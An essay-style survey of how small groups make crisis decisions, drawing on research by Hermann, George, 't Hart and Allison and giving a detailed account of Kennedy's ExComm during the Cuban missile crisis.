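# Small-group crisis decision-making, from the Cuban missile crisis to pandemic cabinets and AI emergencies

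## Why do governments hand urgent decisions to a handful of people?

In small-group crisis decision-making, a few senior officials, usually five to twenty, decide within hours or days how their government will respond to an urgent threat. The departments, committees and legislators that normally shape such decisions contribute little or learn of them afterwards. Political scientists and psychologists have studied the practice since the early decades of the Cold War, first in confrontations between states and later in disasters, riots and financial crises.

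The American decision to fight in Korea is a standard case of urgent decision-making. President Harry Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean attack on the evening of Sunday, 25 June 1950. They were somewhat optimistic at first, but as the South Korean army collapsed, they concluded that the invaders would soon hold the whole peninsula unless the United States intervened. After several smaller measures, Truman committed American ground forces early on Friday, 30 June. The same administration had worked more slowly on NSC-68, a national strategy paper that called for large increases in military spending. Officials drafted it after the first Soviet nuclear explosion in August 1949 and the communist victory in China, and they argued over it through the spring of 1950. Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, uses both episodes to show how surprise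 and shortage of time change the way a government decides.

### What counts as a crisis

Hermann defines a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. He had proposed much the same definition for organisations in a 1963 article, which Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management*. Many later researchers replace surprise with uncertainty, because officials may have expected an event for years and still not know what is happening or what would help. They define a crisis as a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat, with little time and much uncertainty.

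The words "decision-makers see" matter because officials act on their own reading of events. President George W. Bush regarded Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as dangerous but foreseen, and believed that the Department of Homeland Security had plans for it. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2009) say this is why he reacted so differently than he had on 11 September 2001. Of 77 events that they found policymakers saw as highly threatening, only 15 met the full definition by also seeming both urgent and surprising. In 39, about half, policymakers had anticipated the event and thought they had time to act. Much of what outsiders call a crisis can therefore be handled through ordinary government procedures.

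### Why authority moves upward and inward

In urgent cases, decisions move up the hierarchy and fewer people take part in them, a pattern that Hermann's 1963 article named "contraction of authority". The plainest reason is speed. A proposal ordinarily passes through several layers of administration before someone with the power to bind the government signs it. Senior officials already hold that power and can skip the layers. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, whose work Hermann drew on, interviewed officials at a US government department and found that they consulted fewer people on a problem as time pressure grew. He also found that more dangerous problems required both a higher-ranking signature and more coordination between offices, so danger and time pressure have opposite effects on how many people are consulted.

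The law also concentrates decisions in a few people, since statutes and constitutions often give emergency powers to named officers. In the United States, for example, the president's declaration of a disaster area brings the Federal Emergency Management Agency into action. Subordinates also push decisions upward. The sociologist Morris Janowitz observed that as a military situation became critical, officers found it easier to claim that new problems were outside their jurisdiction and needed orders from above.

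Governments shrink the group further to protect secrecy, but this can leave officials uninformed and plans unexamined. After the Soviet Union brought down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, a select group from the National Security Council met the president and agreed that the State Department would issue all statements. The White House press secretary learned of the decision late, and the White House announced that NASA, the space agency, would put out bulletins too. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, describes a less visible problem. The more a government insists on secrecy, the less likely it is that anyone outside a department will examine that department's favourite plan before the leader approves it.

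Leaders also keep the group small because they want advisers they trust. The political scientist Hannes Adomeit wrote that under time pressure the principal players confer only with "the most skillful, most trusted and most powerful co-players". A few close associates can also reassure leaders, which helps them bear the strain of choosing. But the same closeness can make members slow to raise awkward questions, a problem that the psychologist Irving Janis made famous as groupthink.

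The public also expects to see leaders take charge, whether or not their presence would help. In 1985, 39 people died in a crowd panic at the Heysel stadium in Brussels before the European Cup final between Juventus and Liverpool. Belgium's interior minister judged that the officials at the stadium knew more than he did, so he stayed at his apartment, let them decide whether to play the match, and told them he would take responsibility. The press and parliament attacked him for indifference.

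### Where authority does not contract

By the early 1990s most theories of crisis management, and most official plans, took centralisation for granted. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin challenged this in a 1993 article, also in Boin's collection. They pointed out that "centralisation" covered three things: power concentrating in a few executives, power passing from local to central government, and the public turning towards strong leadership or emergency rule. They also described seven patterns in which authority spreads out, stalls or never reaches the top.

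| Pattern | What happens | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Informal decentralisation | Leaders let others take over part of the crisis, whatever the plan says | In December 1975 Dutch ministers already faced a train hijacking when a second group seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam; the city's mayor took a prominent role |
| Formal decentralisation | Leaders delegate authority in advance | US presidents since Eisenhower authorised some commanders to launch a nuclear counter-attack after a crippling strike on Washington |
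| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies bargain and compete over the response | The US armed services fought over the planning of the Iran hostage rescue |
| Non-decision | Officials overlook a choice, leave it to others or decide to hold back | At Heysel the authorities in the VIP lounge never considered stopping the television broadcast |
| Paralysis | Pressure overwhelms the person in charge | In June 1966 Amsterdam's mayor ignored notes about a mob turning on a newspaper and did not tell his advisers |
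| Situational dominance | People on the spot act without waiting for orders | East German guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 under pressure from the crowd |
| Strategic evasion | Leaders insist that the problem belongs to someone else | The British government treated the 1984–85 miners' strike as a matter of law and order |

Time pressure, on their account, leads senior officials in a strict hierarchy to take over decisions, but it can also leave people in the field no time to consult them. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, the masters of nearby ships organised the rescue at sea. The politicians and administrators on land were left to handle the press, the flow of information and a crowd of volunteers. When there is more time, rivalry between agencies returns.

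The seven patterns rest on cases chosen as illustrations, so they show that the alternatives occur but not how often. Hermann and Dayton provide rough frequencies. They found that authority contracted in 61 to 67 per cent of the cases that policymakers saw as urgent, surprising or both, and in 46 per cent of those they had anticipated and had time for. These figures are uncertain because graduate students wrote the case studies, the researchers discarded roughly 30 per cent of them as inadequate, and one of the four groups contains only seven cases. Still, the centralisation thesis seems to describe sudden emergencies fairly well but slow, expected problems poorly.

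It also describes some stages of a decision better than others. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that American presidents are most powerful when they set the agenda and choose among options. Bureaucratic politics weakened in crises but still best explained how the options were developed. A small group at the top may therefore choose freely among options that other people drew up.

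A leader who takes over a decision does not necessarily stop listening. Driskell and Salas (1991) tested this in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* with 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each man believed he was working with a partner shown on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman he outranked. For each of 25 slides, he judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. The patterns had no clear right answer, and the partner usually disagreed. Some of the men also expected tear gas in the room and believed that the team's result depended on their score alone.

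Men who outranked their partner kept their own answer in 73 per cent of disagreements without stress and 60 per cent under stress. For men whose partner outranked them, the figure fell from 57 to 41 per cent. Both groups deferred more under stress, whereas the centralisation thesis predicts that the seniors would defer less. However, two strangers judging checkerboards are very different from a cabinet, and the men had no knowledge of their own to defend. The juniors' result is more worrying for real crisis groups, because a junior member may know a fact that no one else does.

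### What stress and short deadlines do to judgement

George describes the relation between stress and performance as an inverted U. As stress rises, people become more alert and search harder, but past some point their judgement deteriorates. That point differs between individuals and tasks, so the curve can't be used to tell when a particular minister has passed it.

Past that point, George writes, people making complex decisions notice less and may overlook values that are at stake. They consider fewer alternatives, and not necessarily the best ones. They become less receptive to information that challenges their beliefs, tolerate ambiguity badly, and stop searching too early. They lose sight of long-term consequences and side effects, and fall back on solutions that worked before, whether or not these fit. Charles Hermann offers a reason for this last habit that does not depend on emotion.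 He argues that officials have little new information in a sudden crisis, so they fill the gap with incomplete analogies and with what they already thought of the other side.

Much of the early evidence came from the outbreak of the First World War. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, to study messages between European leaders in the weeks before the war. He examined how stress altered their sense of time, their view of the alternatives and the flow of communication. In a later summary that George quotes, Holsti reported that the volume of messages grew enormously, while leaders often disregarded or rejected information that did not fit their expectations. They saw few choices for themselves and their allies but many for their adversaries. This belief is dangerous when both sides hold it, because each then waits for the other to prevent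 the war.

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that a threat leads individuals, groups and organisations to process less information and concentrate control, and so to fall back on their best-learned response. That response may be exactly right if the threat resembles earlier ones, but it does harm when conditions have changed so much that past learning no longer applies. A group that blames the threat on its own failings, or expects to lose, tends instead to fall out with its leaders and loosen control.

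This was a review of older research, and much of its evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. More than four decades after the review, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

Historical cases are also mixed. Britain's prime minister Anthony Eden nearly collapsed physically and emotionally after the failure at Suez in 1956, and Israel's army chief Yitzhak Rabin had to step aside temporarily before the war of June 1967. But George also cites detailed studies of international crises in which the quality of decisions held steady or improved, though the researchers could not measure stress directly. In Hermann and Dayton's sample, policymakers developed options in 71 per cent of the urgent surprises, slightly more often than in the slow, expected cases (65 per cent). The urgent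 surprises differed in that a single way of framing the problem dominated every one, and path dependence, in which early choices constrain later ones, appeared in 71 per cent of them, against 18 per cent of the slow, expected cases. The sample contains only 15 urgent surprises, but the results hint that a hurried group can produce a respectable list of options and still define the problem too narrowly.

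### How to judge a small group's decision

Some crisis groups advise a leader, while others make the decision themselves. Truman chose after hearing his advisers' recommendations, and formally the same was true of Kennedy and the ExComm, his committee in the Cuban missile crisis. When a cabinet reaches a binding decision together, its members share the responsibility. In practice, advisers can take on more than their formal role. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, President Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and left much of the American response to his adviser Henry Kissinger, including the initiative for a nuclear alert.

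The quality of a decision is also separate from its outcome. Suppose a dam is failing above a town. Engineers judge that an emergency repair has an 80 per cent chance of saving every house and a 20 per cent chance of ending in a flood that destroys 1,000. Opening the gates now would certainly destroy 500. The repair has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 houses, so it is clearly the better choice if only houses are at stake. There is still a one in five chance that it will end in disaster and the minister who ordered it will look reckless.

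Outcomes are still some evidence of how carefully a group made its decision. If, for example, careful groups fail 20 per cent of the time, careless groups fail 60 per cent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common, then a group that has failed once has a 25 per cent chance of being careful (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6)). The failure is reason to suspect carelessness, but well short of proof. An investigator learns more by asking which options the group looked for, how it weighed the evidence and what it planned in case it was wrong.

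A decision can end a threat without being legitimate, because the people bound by it may have no good reason to accept how it was made. Popularity at the time is not enough to show legitimacy. In Hermann and Dayton's cases, leaders had credibility with the public in 89 per cent of urgent surprises, when a few people usually decide, and in 61 per cent of slow, expected situations.

Legitimacy depends on at least four things. The first is legal authority, which means that the law in force gave the decision-makers the power they used. Dutch police commanders facing riots in the early 1980s were supposed to request reinforcements through the mayor and the provincial governor, who decided after consulting the Home Office. That took too long, so the commanders called other forces directly and obtained permission afterwards. The shortcut may well have been sensible, but they did not have the authority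 when they took it.

Another test is whether the group represents the people its decisions affect. A group of ten cannot include them all, but someone in the room can have a mandate to speak for those the decision will harm. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin warn that group dynamics and political manipulation may systematically shut out important interests. A leader who invites only trusted colleagues can shut them out unintentionally.

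People outside the group also need a way to challenge the decision while it can still be changed, through a court, a legislature or an official with a right to object. This test is the hardest to meet in a crisis. 't Hart and his co-authors observe that direct parliamentary scrutiny tends to fall as a crisis intensifies, and that most analysts and politicians accept this on the grounds that close scrutiny distracts the responsible authorities and weakens their standing just when they need the public to comply. That concern is real, but reducing scrutiny to avoid paralysis raises the risk of unchecked power, and the case for doing so weakens the longer an emergency lasts.

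The last test is whether the people who made the decision must later answer for it to a parliament, an inquiry, a court or the voters. The Belgian minister at Heysel did so within days. This accountability is most useful when the government can still correct what it did or compensate for it. If the decision is irreversible, the law, the group's membership and the chance to object beforehand matter more.

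## What did Kennedy's committee do in October 1962?

On the morning of 16 October 1962, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. For six days Kennedy and a group of advisers argued in secret about how to get them out. He then announced a naval blockade of the island, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so the group left a fuller record than most crisis groups have.

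### Who sat on ExComm

In its first week the group had neither a name nor a fixed membership. Kennedy gave it both on 22 October, in *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962). He made himself chairman, ordered daily meetings at 10 a.m. and named twelve other regular members by their offices. The members from the State Department were Secretary Dean Rusk, Under Secretary George Ball and Ambassador-at-Large Llewellyn Thompson. Those from the Pentagon were Secretary Robert McNamara, his deputy Roswell Gilpatric and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others were Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone, Bundy, presidential counsel and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother.

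Attendance did not always match this list. Smith (1988), who was executive secretary of the National Security Council, includes Alexis Johnson, a deputy under secretary of state, and Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary for Latin America, in the first week's group. Kennedy's order named neither of their offices. It did name the vice president's, but his name is missing from the attendance lists for 19 and 20 October. On 19 October, Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, argued for an air strike, but he never became a member. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, came to some meetings.

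The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* includes McCone's list of those present at the first formal meeting, on 23 October. The list omits Rusk, Dillon and Sorensen. Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library, counts 59 other people who eventually had clearance to attend. The heads of the army, navy, air force and marines had no seats of their own, and neither did anyone from Congress.

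### From air strike to blockade

On 16 October, McNamara set out three courses, which Chang and Kornbluh recount in their documentary history of the crisis. The government could openly approach Fidel Castro, Khrushchev and America's allies; announce surveillance of Cuba and a blockade against further weapons; or attack, beginning with an air strike on the missiles. McNamara and others thought diplomacy was unlikely to work, and much of the day's discussion was about an attack. Morgan's review of the scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), reports that Kennedy himself favoured an air strike at first.

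Doubts about a strike grew over the next two days. It would miss some of the missiles, kill many Russians and leave no room for diplomacy. By the evening of 18 October Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade, but he had yet to hear from the Joint Chiefs as a group.

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the morning of October 19, just after they had agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes the tape of the meeting. General Curtis LeMay of the air force said a blockade would lead straight to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy feared the Soviet Union would answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, leaving him no reply except nuclear weapons. LeMay thought weakness in Cuba would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin. General David Shoup of the marines wondered how the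 government could explain its alarm, since missiles in the Soviet Union had threatened Americans for months. But he too wanted any attack to be overwhelming, and after Kennedy left, the tape recorded him complaining about doing things piecemeal.

The chiefs did not win Kennedy over, but they may have made him less sure of the blockade. Bundy may have done so too, having switched overnight from favouring no action to favouring a surprise strike. Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open and asked his brother to "pull the group together". He then left for a campaign trip to Ohio and Illinois, which he had kept on his schedule to hide the crisis.

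The advisers spent the rest of the day at the State Department without Kennedy. Leonard Meeker, a department lawyer who took part, recorded the discussion in *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Teaching American History, 1962). One participant thought the previous evening's meeting had settled on a blockade, but Taylor quickly said he had not agreed. Bundy, Acheson, Dillon and McCone also argued for an air strike, while McNamara held to the blockade and Ball wavered.

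President Kennedy influenced the discussion even when he was absent. Bundy told the meeting that he had spoken to the president that morning and felt there was more work to do. Robert Kennedy replied with a grin that he too had spoken to the president, very recently, and that the memory of Pearl Harbor would make a surprise attack very hard for his brother.

Towards one o'clock Rusk said that the decision belonged to the president and that the group owed him fully prepared alternatives. Alexis Johnson led a team that drafted the blockade plan, and Bundy drafted the air strike plan with Dillon, Acheson and Taylor. At four o'clock the teams met to criticise each other's work. They spent about two hours on the blockade and changed the plan in response to some of the objections. They spent little more than half an hour on the air strike, so the group tested the blockade plan much more thoroughly.

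During the afternoon McNamara and others began to say that an air strike could still follow if the blockade failed. This made it easier for supporters of a strike to accept a blockade as the first step, and by evening Robert Kennedy firmly favoured the blockade. But Meeker recorded no answer to Taylor, who had said that morning that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike because the missiles would be operational within days.

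Kennedy returned to Washington, pretending to have a minor illness, and heard both plans on the afternoon of 20 October. Meeker's notes and the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show that several advisers had changed their positions by then.

| Adviser | Morning of 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Blockade | Blockade, then negotiations in which the United States would offer something in return |
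| Taylor | Air strike | Air strike |
| Bundy | Air strike | Presented the air strike plan |
| Dillon | Air strike | Blockade, then a strike after 72 hours without a response |
| McCone | Air strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Robert Kennedy | Against a surprise attack | Blockade, then a strike if the build-up continued |
| Rusk | No view recorded | Blockade, with a strike only after seeing how Moscow and the allies reacted |

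McNamara warned that the Joint Chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties, would kill several thousand Russians and would probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy pointed out that waiting was dangerous too, because intelligence analysts expected the number of operational missiles to rise from 16 to about 50 by mid-December. He chose the blockade and ordered the military to have a strike on the missiles ready in three days. Stevenson wanted to offer the American missiles in Turkey and the naval base at Guantánamo in exchange for the Soviet missiles. Kennedy sharply refused to give up the base, but he was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey if Moscow raised them, and so accepted in principle the concession that helped end the crisis a week later.

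### The blockade and the Jupiter assurance

Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, after briefing congressional leaders. From then on, ExComm spent much of its time on operational questions, such as when to stop the first ship and where to find merchant vessels for a possible invasion. On 25 October it discussed whether to intercept the Soviet tanker Bucharest, which the navy let through. Covert action continued during the blockade. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the file* (1962), McCone told the committee on 26 October about a CIA plan to land ten intelligence teams in Cuba by submarine.

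On the morning of 27 October the members considered a rambling letter from Khrushchev, who offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised never to invade Cuba. Then a second letter arrived, also demanding that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most members wanted to make the no-invasion promise and ignore the new demand. Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. He knew the Jupiters were obsolete and thought Khrushchev would settle sooner if he could present their removal as a win.

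While the committee argued, it learned that a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace and that Soviet forces had shot down another over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. Kennedy had earlier said he would answer such an attack by striking the missile battery responsible, but he decided against it because a strike would kill Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was offering a deal.

The committee agreed on a formal reply that included the promise not to invade Cuba and did not mention the Jupiters. When the meeting ended at 7.45 p.m., Kennedy asked his brother and a few others to stay behind. He told them that he would also promise privately to withdraw the Jupiters in four or five months, and swore them to secrecy. Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for an answer within a day. Khrushchev and his colleagues accepted on the morning of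 28 October.

Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* reports that only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the assurance. The others had no chance to object to it. Those who knew kept it secret for about 25 years. Lyndon Johnson was not told, and he became president a year after the crisis without knowing how it had been resolved. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have negotiated more seriously over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had made a concession. No one can test that, but the secrecy left Johnson with a false impression of what toughness had achieved.

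### What the tapes changed

Until the tapes became available, the standard accounts came from people close to Kennedy. Even Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which used the crisis to compare three models of government action, relied on memoirs and other recollections. It appeared two years before the public learned of the recordings.

The best-known insider account is *Thirteen Days*. Robert Kennedy drafted it to help his presidential campaign, and Sorensen edited it heavily for publication after Robert Kennedy was assassinated in 1968. Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, draws on the historian Sheldon Stern's work with the tapes and concludes that Robert Kennedy exaggerated his importance as an advocate of restraint. The written records support this. On 19 October he objected to a surprise attack, but that afternoon he also said it would be better for future generations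 to face the Soviet threat and eliminate it now. The next day he called this the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, then backed a blockade with a strike to follow.

Gibson compared recordings of the ExComm meetings on 23 and 25 October with notes that participants took at the time. The note-takers cut and reworded what they heard, which allowed them to leave out signs of disagreement. Historians still rely on notes like Meeker's to trace how opinion moved on 19 October, because Kennedy's recorder did not cover the State Department discussions.

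In *Avoiding catastrophe*, Gibson (2011) uses the tapes to study how the group settled on a blockade when every option looked bad. He treats the discussions as a series of stories about possible futures. The obvious danger was that if the blockade failed, the United States might have to attack missiles that had become ready to fire in the meantime. Gibson finds that Kennedy's choice depended on the group suppressing talk of this outcome. Speakers left it out of their scenarios, held back from mentioning it or described it vaguely. When someone did raise it, others did not pursue it or cut the story short.

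According to Morgan, Gibson similarly found that members stopped discussing whether letting the Bucharest pass would make Kennedy look weak. They also avoided discussing the risk that answering only the no-invasion offer would lose them the missile trade, the first real path out of the crisis. Gibson attributes these gaps to the need for consensus at each stage, and thinks members adjusted their debate to what they knew of Kennedy's leanings.

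The minutes of 20 October complicate the argument about the blockade. Kennedy said that more missiles would become operational during it. Rusk asked Taylor whether they dared to attack operational sites, and Dillon warned that the Cubans might launch the missiles. They were aware of the danger, but they agreed to a blockade with a possible later strike without settling whether that strike would be too dangerous to order. This is the step that Gibson's account explains well.

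### What the committee did not know

An earlier decision by another small group had left ExComm short of time. On 10 September senior officials under Bundy judged regular U-2 flights over central Cuba too risky. The flights stopped for five weeks, just as the missiles were arriving. Morgan argues that finding the missiles earlier would have left more time for diplomacy.

The members also had a poor understanding of why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. They mostly assumed he wanted leverage over Berlin. Bernstein finds that none of them suggested he might be protecting Cuba from an American attack, although some knew of secret CIA raids on the island. Few considered that he was trying to catch up in long-range missiles. Morgan considers these last two motives the strongest and notes that Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. The group had settled on a single framing, as happened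 in all the urgent surprises that Hermann and Dayton studied.

Bernstein believes that this narrow view of Soviet motives also limited the options. On 18 October Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy that the United States should try secret diplomacy first, since it could still turn to other measures if that failed. No one on the committee pressed the idea. Kennedy had reason to worry about delay, because construction of the missile sites was moving quickly. Still, the committee never examined secret diplomacy as closely as it examined the blockade.

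The committee badly underestimated Soviet forces in Cuba. McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel on the island, when there were about 43,000. American officials also did not know that the Soviet Union had sent 104 nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons that could be used against an invasion. They learned of these at a conference in Havana in 1992, where McNamara had to grab the table to steady himself, Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962*. For several days in 1962 the local Soviet commander, not Moscow, had controlled the weapons. McNamara put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 per cent. The figure has no real basis, but the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy that an invasion could begin a week after an air strike.

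Four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba also carried nuclear weapons. McNamara had the navy devise a signal to tell submarines to surface, using harmless explosive charges and an underwater sound. The United States told the Kremlin about the signal, but there is no evidence that the information reached the captains. On 27 October American forces dropped practice charges on one of the submarines, B-59, which eventually had to surface for lack of battery power and oxygen. Bernstein writes that a submarine captain apparently came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and Katzenstein counts Vasili Arkhipov, an officer aboard B-59, among the people whose actions prevented an accidental war.

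The committee could not explain why Soviet forces had shot down Anderson's plane while Khrushchev was seeking a settlement. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on U-2s, but the officers in Cuba expected an invasion, so a general there gave permission to fire while his commander was out.

### Was it process, caution or luck?

Many early writers credited Kennedy's skilful management for the peaceful ending, and Janis praised ExComm as a group that avoided groupthink. Katzenstein describes a recent version of this view by the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, who call the meetings "models of free-wheeling discussions" and say that Kennedy broke the deadlock at the end. Katzenstein objects that ten days of talk never produced agreement between hawks and doves, and that Kennedy was working behind his advisers' backs. The first objection is weak, because Rusk had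 asked the group for alternatives and Kennedy did not need a consensus to act. The second is stronger, because the final bargain included a concession that most of the committee had resisted and about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew nothing about.

The evidence that the committee's discussions mattered is stronger for the first week. Kennedy favoured an air strike at first, but four days of argument gave him strong reasons to try something less violent first. Having time mattered as much as the quality of the discussion. If news of the missiles had leaked on 16 October, he might have had to choose before his advisers had developed the case for a blockade. Bundy, who ran ExComm for Kennedy, later told him that it was good for making major decisions but had been no use for forward planning, except in that first week.

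Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles received less scrutiny. He did not consult his intelligence analysts or his aide Oleg Troyanovsky, who had grown up in the United States and expected a hostile reaction. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him of a political explosion in America, and his senior colleague Anastas Mikoyan openly opposed the plan. Khrushchev went ahead anyway, so more consultation might not have changed his mind. But he had made little effort to test his belief that Kennedy would accept the missiles.

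On 27 October Kennedy was more cautious than his committee. He refused to retaliate for the lost U-2 and added an assurance that the US would remove its 15 obsolete Jupiter missiles. That assurance may not have been necessary, since Khrushchev had first offered to settle for the no-invasion promise alone, but it was a small concession to reduce the risk of war. Kennedy had been less careful earlier. In September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and on 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care". He also chose a public confrontation before trying private talks.

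Khrushchev's retreat was just as necessary. He had proposed terms before Anderson was shot down. Anderson's death made him more anxious to finish the deal, as did a message from Castro urging him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev deserves credit for backing down, but he had created much of the danger.

Both leaders also depended on people they could not supervise. On 25 October a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at what he took for a saboteur climbing the fence. The intruder was a bear, but the wrong alarm sounded at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed planes headed for take-off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators mistook a test tape for a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research Katzenstein draws on, found many such incidents. Some ended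 safely because people or safeguards worked, rather than through luck. But ExComm rarely discussed accidents, and McNamara later concluded that crises of this kind cannot be managed and that governments must avoid them. The committee's deliberations help explain why Kennedy did not order an attack, but not why no one lower in the chain of command started a war by mistake.

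## Who decides in a crisis: one mind, several organisations or bargaining officials?

Histories of the missile crisis often say that the United States chose a blockade, as if the country were one person. Allison (1969) argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that most analysts think this way without noticing. He compared them to someone who watches chess on a screen that shows only the moves and assumes that one player is moving the white pieces. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by a fixed routine, or several people with different aims might be bargaining over every move. Allison turned these possibilities into three models, which he expanded in the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*.

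### The three models

In the rational-actor model (Model I), the unit of analysis is the government's choice. The analyst treats the government as a single person with one consistent set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's results. This person picks the option that best serves the goals. The analyst can then reason backwards from an act to its purpose: if the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, it must have had a goal that the missiles served. In general, the model predicts that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow or its chance of success falls.

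The organisational process model (Model II) explains a government's actions as the result of organisations following their procedures. Allison pictured a government as a loose alliance of organisations with a few leaders on top. Each organisation handles part of a problem, relies on the information it collects and acts through rehearsed programmes that it can't rewrite during a crisis. Leaders choose which programmes to run but have little control over the details. In 1914, for example, Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no workable routine for partial mobilisation. On this model, an organisation will probably act tomorrow very much as it does today and will handle unrehearsed tasks badly.

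In the bureaucratic politics model (Model III), a government's action is the outcome of bargaining among officials. They share power but have different responsibilities and ideas of the national interest, and each has a department and a career to protect. Deadlines push them to take firm positions even when the arguments are almost evenly balanced, because a hesitant adviser loses to a confident one. The government may end up doing something that none of them intended.

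The model also predicts that officials' jobs will shape their opinions, an idea often summarised as "where you stand depends on where you sit". When the American armed services argued over the B-36 bomber, Admiral Arthur Radford called it a bad gamble with national security, while the air force secretary, Stuart Symington, praised its power to destroy distant targets.

Allison used the models to make forecasts as well as to explain the past.

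| Question in 1968–69 | One rational actor | Several organisations | Bargaining officials | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a nuclear attack less likely? | Both sides can retaliate after being hit | Safe launch controls and alert routines | The officials able to order an attack understand its consequences | No country has made a nuclear attack since |
| Will the superpowers agree not to deploy missile defences? | Many analysts expected success | Unlikely, because a ban would gut the Soviet air defence organisation | Easier if powerful officials keep their power bases | A 1972 treaty limited the defences but let the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow |
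| When will North Vietnam surrender? | When the costs exceed the benefits, so bombing should help | Later than that, because military reports will understate the losses | When opponents of the war gain power in Hanoi | It never surrendered, and it won the war in 1975 |

The missile defence forecast is the most useful test. The rational-actor analysts were right that the two governments could reach a deal, but the treaty did not ban missile defences entirely and left the existing Soviet system in place, as the other two models implied. The Vietnam forecasts all assumed a surrender that did not happen.

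### Why a blockade?

In Allison's rational-actor account, the blockade was the best of six options. Kennedy had publicly promised to act against offensive missiles, so doing nothing would have made other American commitments hard to believe. The Soviet Union could veto any action by the UN Security Council. A secret offer to Castro could not remove the missiles because Soviet troops controlled them. An invasion would set American soldiers against Soviet ones, and the air force could not promise that an air strike would destroy every missile. A blockade was firmer than a protest and less violent than an attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, and any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the United States was far stronger.

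Allison admitted that an imaginative analyst can find a rationale for almost anything a government does. The rationale for the blockade also has a gap, because the blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Gibson found that the advisers avoided talking through this danger, which explains their agreement better than a careful weighing of drawbacks does.

The organisational account begins before ExComm met. Kennedy thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later, and their timing depended on routine. On 12 September a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. Such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, so the intelligence chiefs did not have this one on 19 September, when they concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. On 4 October officials decided to photograph western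 Cuba, but the air force and the CIA then fought over whose pilots should fly the mission, and the successful flight took place ten days after the decision.

Routine also limited the options. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The air force began with an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its proposal covered airports, storage depots and, in deference to the navy, artillery near Guantánamo. American manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to make extensive bombing necessary. A closer study in the second week found that moving them took six days, but ExComm had by then rejected the surgical strike without examining it carefully.

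The bargaining account starts with Kennedy's political position. He had spent weeks denying Republican claims about Soviet weapons in Cuba, so the discovery of missiles there was a personal humiliation as well as a military problem. McNamara first argued that the missiles made little strategic difference. When he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response, he turned to the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen joined him, so the blockade had the backing of the advisers the president trusted most. The president was less comfortable with the main supporters of an air strike, and the air force's estimate gave him another reason to doubt them.

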